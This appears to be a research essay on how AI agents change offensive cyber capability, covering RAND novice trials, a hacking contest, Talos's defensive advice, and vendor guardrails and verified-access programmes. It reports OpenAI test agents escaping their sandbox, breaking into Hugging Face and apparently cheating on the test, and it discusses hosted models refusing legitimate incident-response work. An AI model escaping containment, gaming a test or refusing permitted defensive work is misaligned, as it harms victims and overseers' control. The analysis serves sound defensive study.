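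Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps that makes up a complete attack. The tasks covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Nearly everyone failed to complete the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

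This suggests that AI narrows the gap, whereas a force multiplier would widen it. But the estimated gains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people, and 18 points would be only seven of them. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain.

The speed results show the same pattern and are equally uncertain. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These figures exclude people who didn't finish, including any who spent hours following wrong advice from AI.

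In the trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, rather than making them better at every step. This fits fairly well with Talos's picture of novices who could start a project but not develop it. The trial is also weak evidence against the idea that experts gain more from AI than novices do.

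### The same challenges with a coding agent

The participants used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice and carry it out themselves, whereas most of the people in Talos's logs used coding agents. RAND later gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, using simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*).

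The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the people had failed to solve in the eight hours they were given. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers stepped in only when a program got stuck. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so at least one success did not start from scratch.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out attacks of this difficulty. This is plausible, but they didn't test the agent with novices. A beginner might choose the wrong goal, fail to notice that the agent had stopped, or give up after a refusal. Still, these are much smaller obstacles than understanding and running an exploit, and the OALABS attacker evidently got past them.

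The follow-up shows that the original trial is a poor guide to what novices can do today. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, the length would roughly triple in the eight months between the models of August 2025 and those of April 2026, and reach about ten times its August 2025 level by December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since surpassed earlier projections. The move from chatbot to agent probably helped too, and RAND's two studies can't separate its effect from that of better models.

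### Other comparisons of novices and experts

A hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box provides a larger but less controlled comparison. In its 36 challenges, 120 teams used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams worked without AI. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the teams without AI, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. AI teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges overall but 1.69 times as many among the top 5%, and the best team without AI beat the best AI team.

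These figures suggest that AI helped weaker teams most. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports nearly the opposite from the same contest, with large productivity gains for experienced teams and worse outcomes for less skilled ones. The contest can't show which conclusion is right because teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Teams able to set up an agent may already have been more skilled or more committed. A team's final rank also partly reflects help from AI, so it isn't a measure of prior skill. The top 5% of the AI teams also consists of only six teams.

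In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple offensive tasks. Those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. This supports the finding that AI helps beginners, but the study had no expert group, so it can't show whether beginners or experts benefit more.

Experts are hard to recruit in useful numbers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) had 41 participants, but only three counted as experts at this kind of contest. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice, already a skilled IT professional, and compared this person's results with those of national contest participants without AI agents.

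Researchers have also tested people on defensive tasks. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), 34 people judged whether e-mails were fraudulent and 24 looked for intrusions, first without AI and then with it, so any improvement could come partly from practice. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) avoids this problem in a pilot study of repairing vulnerable code. Each participant fixes two flaws alone and two with AI, and the groups swap which flaws they get help with. Hidden tests check whether the repairs work. But repairing code and spotting fraudulent e-mails take different skills from breaking in, so these studies bear only indirectly on Talos's claim.

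Controlled evidence about attackers' skill is therefore scarce. Of these studies, only RAND's randomly assigned AI to both novices and technical people and had them carry out complete attacks. The models it used are more than a year old.

### Skills the tests don't measure

RAND's challenges gave people a target and a goal, and nobody defended the systems. A real attacker has to find a worthwhile victim, avoid detection and turn stolen data into money. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend tests with active defenders. An agent that can solve every prepared challenge might still trigger an alarm within minutes on a well-run network.

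Participants in the tests are also told whether they have succeeded, whereas the bulk-mail operator in Talos's logs had to spot the false delivery figures without help. Prior skill may therefore matter less for breaking into a poorly protected system than for running an operation over several months, which several of Talos's best examples involve.

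## Proposals for defenders and AI companies

Cisco Talos advises companies to plan for attackers whose AI models will help them. Biasini told Axios that companies need to build their own guardrails. AI companies have responded with stricter guardrails and special access for security professionals whose identity they have checked. David Bianco of Talos wants organisations to set the limits on the models they use.

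### Talos's advice to organisations

Talos's advice covers both outsiders who attack with AI agents and a company's own agents, which an outsider may mislead or take over. Biasini told IT Brew that companies should keep an inventory of their agents, limit what each one can reach and do, and watch for malicious add-ons that employees download. He also wants companies to record prompts and responses so they can later reconstruct how someone manipulated an agent.

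Such records helped OALABS trace the theft of a developer's Claude Code installation. But they can contain secrets, so a company that keeps them has to protect them.

Biasini recommends using decoys to catch hostile agents. A company can send traffic for unused addresses on its internal network to a place it monitors. Employees have little reason to scan those addresses, so a scan probably deserves investigation. AI agents may be especially easy to catch with decoys. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) summarises work by the Talos researcher Martin Lee, who uses a language model to imitate Linux servers and internet-connected devices. He argues that automated attack tools prioritise speed and scale over checking whether a system is real.

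Decoys do catch attacks. Darktrace's decoy server, for example, caught the React2Shell mining script. But an intruder with a stolen login for the server they want may never touch a decoy. An operator could presumably also tell an agent to look for signs of one.

Talos also expects more vulnerabilities and security alerts, and recommends using AI agents to sort them so that human analysts can focus on the important ones. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) offers good evidence for this approach. The company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged a break-in in July, and its agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

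The main drawback is cost. Biasini points out that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to analyse a huge amount of data to find the few events that matter. Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting for security work and found that none was clearly best. It warns that a very capable model may take half an hour to analyse one log, a rate of only 48 a day. Higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers.

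### The Hugging Face incident and Talos's forecast

The intruder at Hugging Face was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left out the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

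The agents escaped from the isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software packages. They then found Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and broke into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

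Cisco Talos used the incident to support its forecast of autonomous attackers. It argued that the capabilities exist, that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent", and that threat actors will eventually supply it. The claim that the capabilities exist is well supported, because the agents broke into a defended company without a person directing the attack. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also available to OpenAI's customers.

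But criminals lacked both the intent and the same capabilities. An internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release performed most of the work in the incident, and OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards, so the incident can't show whether a criminal could get the same help from a model with its usual guardrails.

OpenAI later found that its production filters would have flagged the models' work on the test as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products could also make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Those experiments concerned models that stray from their task, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a user deliberately asks for an attack.

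Hephaestus is better evidence for Talos's forecast because a criminal ran it against real victims, with little sign of human involvement during the intrusions. OpenAI shares the forecast and calls attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat.

The incident also supports Talos's advice to limit agents' access and monitor what they do. Many of OpenAI's test jobs shared one login for the package service, and in June agents used that login to gain administrator control. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. However, that judgment is made in hindsight, and the test had continued after the June alert.

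### Stricter guardrails

The best argument for stricter guardrails is that most of the attackers in Talos's logs apparently used models that a company hosts and can therefore restrict. According to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, so Anthropic can make Fable's filters stricter without training a new model. In Anthropic's own tests, a persistent automated attacker succeeded about a tenth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8.

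The software developer and blogger Willison notes that Fable is more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a vulnerability into a working attack. This limit is sensible because a programmer can often fix a flaw without attacking anything, but it causes trouble for bug bounty researchers, who may have to demonstrate what an attacker could do.

To reconstruct the break-in, Hugging Face needed a model to read real attack commands and code, but the hosted models' guardrails blocked its requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers.

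Cisco Talos says that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response. This is plausible, but Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't say how long any delay lasted. The refusals also came during the analysis of the logs, after the company's own monitoring had detected the intrusion.

OALABS argues that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can reword a request or change models. OALABS concluded from its earlier study of a leaked ransomware manual that often the only difference between a red team exercise and a ransomware attack is who pays for the report, which a filter can't detect by examining the technical work.

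Attackers can also exploit refusals. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, an article from WWT, an IT reseller that sells security services, describes malware that contains prohibited text, such as instructions for making weapons, so that an AI scanner will refuse to examine the file. A stricter filter could make this trick more effective. The article also cites a Cloudflare test in which detection accuracy fell as low as 12%. But that test used messages aimed at the AI and hid the malicious code in large files, so the figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from refusals.

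These objections are weak when no client could authorize the request. For example, the OALABS attacker asked questions about ransom, and Anthropic prohibits extortion even for professionals it has verified.

### How guardrails can fail in both directions

Talos complains that guardrails block too little crime and too much defensive work. Both can be true because guardrails classify requests mainly by their text and the surrounding conversation, and wording can be a poor guide to purpose. Hugging Face's defensive requests looked dangerous because they were full of attack code, while the malicious instructions in Hephaestus looked harmless because they used neutral words.

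A stricter filter of the same kind would probably catch more criminals but also block more defenders. To reduce both errors, an AI company needs better information, such as who is asking and what they have permission to do.

Bianco overstates the case, though, when he writes in Cisco Talos's article *The safety penalty* that the adversary "pays none of this penalty". In the logs Talos analyzed, the operators behind the Android TV tools and the Telegram app attacks both lost time arguing with models that refused. The Hugging Face incident doesn't support his claim either, because OpenAI itself had relaxed the guardrails and no criminal had found a way around them.

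### Verified access for professionals

If a model can't tell a professional from a criminal during a conversation, the AI company can check the person beforehand. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders broad access that grows with trust, validation and safeguards. OpenAI now offers its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is similar. The table shows both programmes at the start of December 2026.

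| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
| Open to individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, apart from some exceptions |
| Work at the first level | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities and fixes |
| Work at higher levels | Authorized penetration tests and writing exploits, with tests of critical infrastructure at the Specialized level | Advanced authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
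| Newest models | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 at every level | GPT-6.2 models refuse less only with Red |
| Serving customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Outside the programme, with a separate partner programme |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic may need a government identity document and a live photograph. Organisations supply their registration details and describe their security work. Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent client work. A criminal could try to meet these conditions, but that would be far harder than claiming permission in a prompt.

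Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team Access reviews. It still prohibits denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data for all users. Both companies warn that their models may refuse some requests from approved users.

The Bugcrowd researcher in Talos's logs could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which covers independent bug bounty work within a programme's rules. The Portuguese-speaking tester could not get Red Team Access as an individual, and a firm doing this work for clients would need an additional approval. The exclusion of individuals may frustrate honest freelancers, who often work alone.

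Verifying a user also doesn't show that they have permission to test a particular target. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation still relies on the user's word. A verified consultant could go beyond what a client agreed to, as the Portuguese-speaking tester apparently did on the shared-hosting server.

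Some legitimate defenders can't join these programs. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access, according to an October version of the company's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

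Users can also lose access unexpectedly. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI apologises for an error in its verification process, after which it removed access from the people affected and asked them to apply again. A security team relying on this access during an attack would need an alternative.

#### What verification could have done for Hugging Face

In mid-July, Anthropic offered verification only for Opus and Sonnet, so verification could have reduced refusals from Opus but not from Fable. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme after the incident.

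A similar victim would have more options today, because both programmes cover incident response at the first level. Under OpenAI's current rules, however, a company with only Blue approval would still face the standard safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models, though it would get fewer refusals on some earlier models, including GPT-6 Sol. The company would also need approval before an attack, because even a two-day review could take as long as a weekend break-in.

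Verification doesn't solve the confidentiality problem either. Hugging Face saw an advantage in keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. Anthropic normally requires verified customers to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. It plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

#### Stolen accounts

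A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because it comes with fewer refusals and a legitimate owner's reputation. The OALABS attacker used a web developer's copy of Claude Code, and Anthropic found a hacktivist using stolen API keys. If the legitimate owners had been verified and had turned on the extra access, the thieves might have received it too. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, so one employee's carelessness could give a thief that access.

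Both companies have tightened their rules for logging in. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to register a physical security key, and they can lose access if they remove it. Anthropic's Defense Access currently allows API keys that last no more than seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will prohibit API keys and require phishing-resistant logins. Red Team and Specialized Access already have these requirements.

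Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them, but seven days can be enough. ShinyHunters' associates needed less than two days for one of their largest thefts. Physical security keys make it much harder to log in with a stolen password, but they don't necessarily stop an intruder who copies a valid session token or controls a computer where the owner is already logged in.

OpenAI also restricts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model with its own approval process, to approved network addresses. This could have stopped somebody like the OALABS attacker from moving a stolen installation to another server, but not from using it on the developer's own server, where the intrusion began. Account checks work best together with monitoring, because a web designer's account that starts attacking companies should look suspicious whoever is using it.

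### Safeguards controlled by the user's organisation

Bianco doesn't think verification by an AI company goes far enough. In his August 2026 article on the "safety penalty", he argued that an analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand after each refusal, and that the time lost during an attack helps the intruder. He wants the organisation to have the final say over what its AI may do, which he calls operational sovereignty.

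In the newsletter that followed, Bianco explained that he isn't opposed to guardrails but wants them in the software an organisation builds around the model, where its security team can adjust them and, when authorised, temporarily remove one. He considers this especially important because a defender can catch an attacker by noticing any single step of an attack, and a model that refuses to examine the evidence weakens that advantage.

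He describes four ways to get this control. An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, which gives it full control but requires expensive chips and specialist staff. It can run its own model on a rented service, although private capacity is often scarce and shared capacity may bring the provider's filters back. It can use a hosted model for most work and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted one, as long as both models interpret the request the same way. Or several organisations in an industry can share a model, but they have to agree on the rules and may all need it at once during a large attack.

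The automatic fallback seems the most practical choice for many companies. They could keep using the best hosted models and would need a second model only for refused requests. Hugging Face similarly recommends that companies have a capable model tested and ready to run themselves before an incident happens. Bianco also suggests measuring refusals first, which is good advice because a company that rarely gets them has less reason to pay for another system.

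The strongest reply to Bianco comes from the Hugging Face incident itself. OpenAI controlled its own safeguards, had a legitimate reason to reduce them and knew far more about its models than most companies do, yet it failed to contain its agents. This shows that an organisation can misjudge the risk and that somebody else may be harmed as a result. It isn't an argument against every local model, because a model that reads logs and can't reach the internet is much less dangerous than agents with orders to exploit software.

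An intruder could also take over an unrestricted model on a company's server. The model's developer would have no account to suspend and might never learn of the misuse.

Whether the company or the user should control a model's safeguards depends on the work. An organisation that analyses its own logs suffers most of the harm when a model refuses, so it has a good claim to decide. When a model can attack outside systems, strangers may suffer if the safeguards are too weak, so there is a stronger case for an outside check. Hugging Face takes a similar middle position, recommending a local model but stating that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

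### What open-weight and uncensored models change

The spread of open-weight and uncensored models weakens Talos's advice to companies the least, because access limits and decoys work whichever model an attacker uses. A company can record only the prompts given to its own agents, but it can still use those records to see how an outsider misled one of them.

Stricter guardrails lose more of their effect, because an attacker can switch models after a refusal, as the Telegram operator did. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, concluded in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is a fair argument about tasks that both kinds of model do equally well. But switching still takes time, many attackers in the recovered logs stayed with hosted models, and some attacks may need abilities that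 open-weight models don't yet have.

The further hosted models are ahead of open-weight ones, the more reason a defender has to go through the checks for verified access, and the more reason a thief has to steal a verified account. Bianco believes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and GLM-5.2 was evidently good enough to analyse Hugging Face's logs. Its work on the logs doesn't show whether it could match the best hosted models at finding new flaws.

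Of the proposals, user-controlled safeguards depend most on open-weight models, because a company usually can't download a leading hosted model and set its own rules. Criminals can download the same open-weight models, so an organisation that adopts one for defence adds little to what they can already get, provided it keeps its own copy secure. But an AI company that removed the guardrails from a more capable hosted model for every customer would give criminals something they don't already have.
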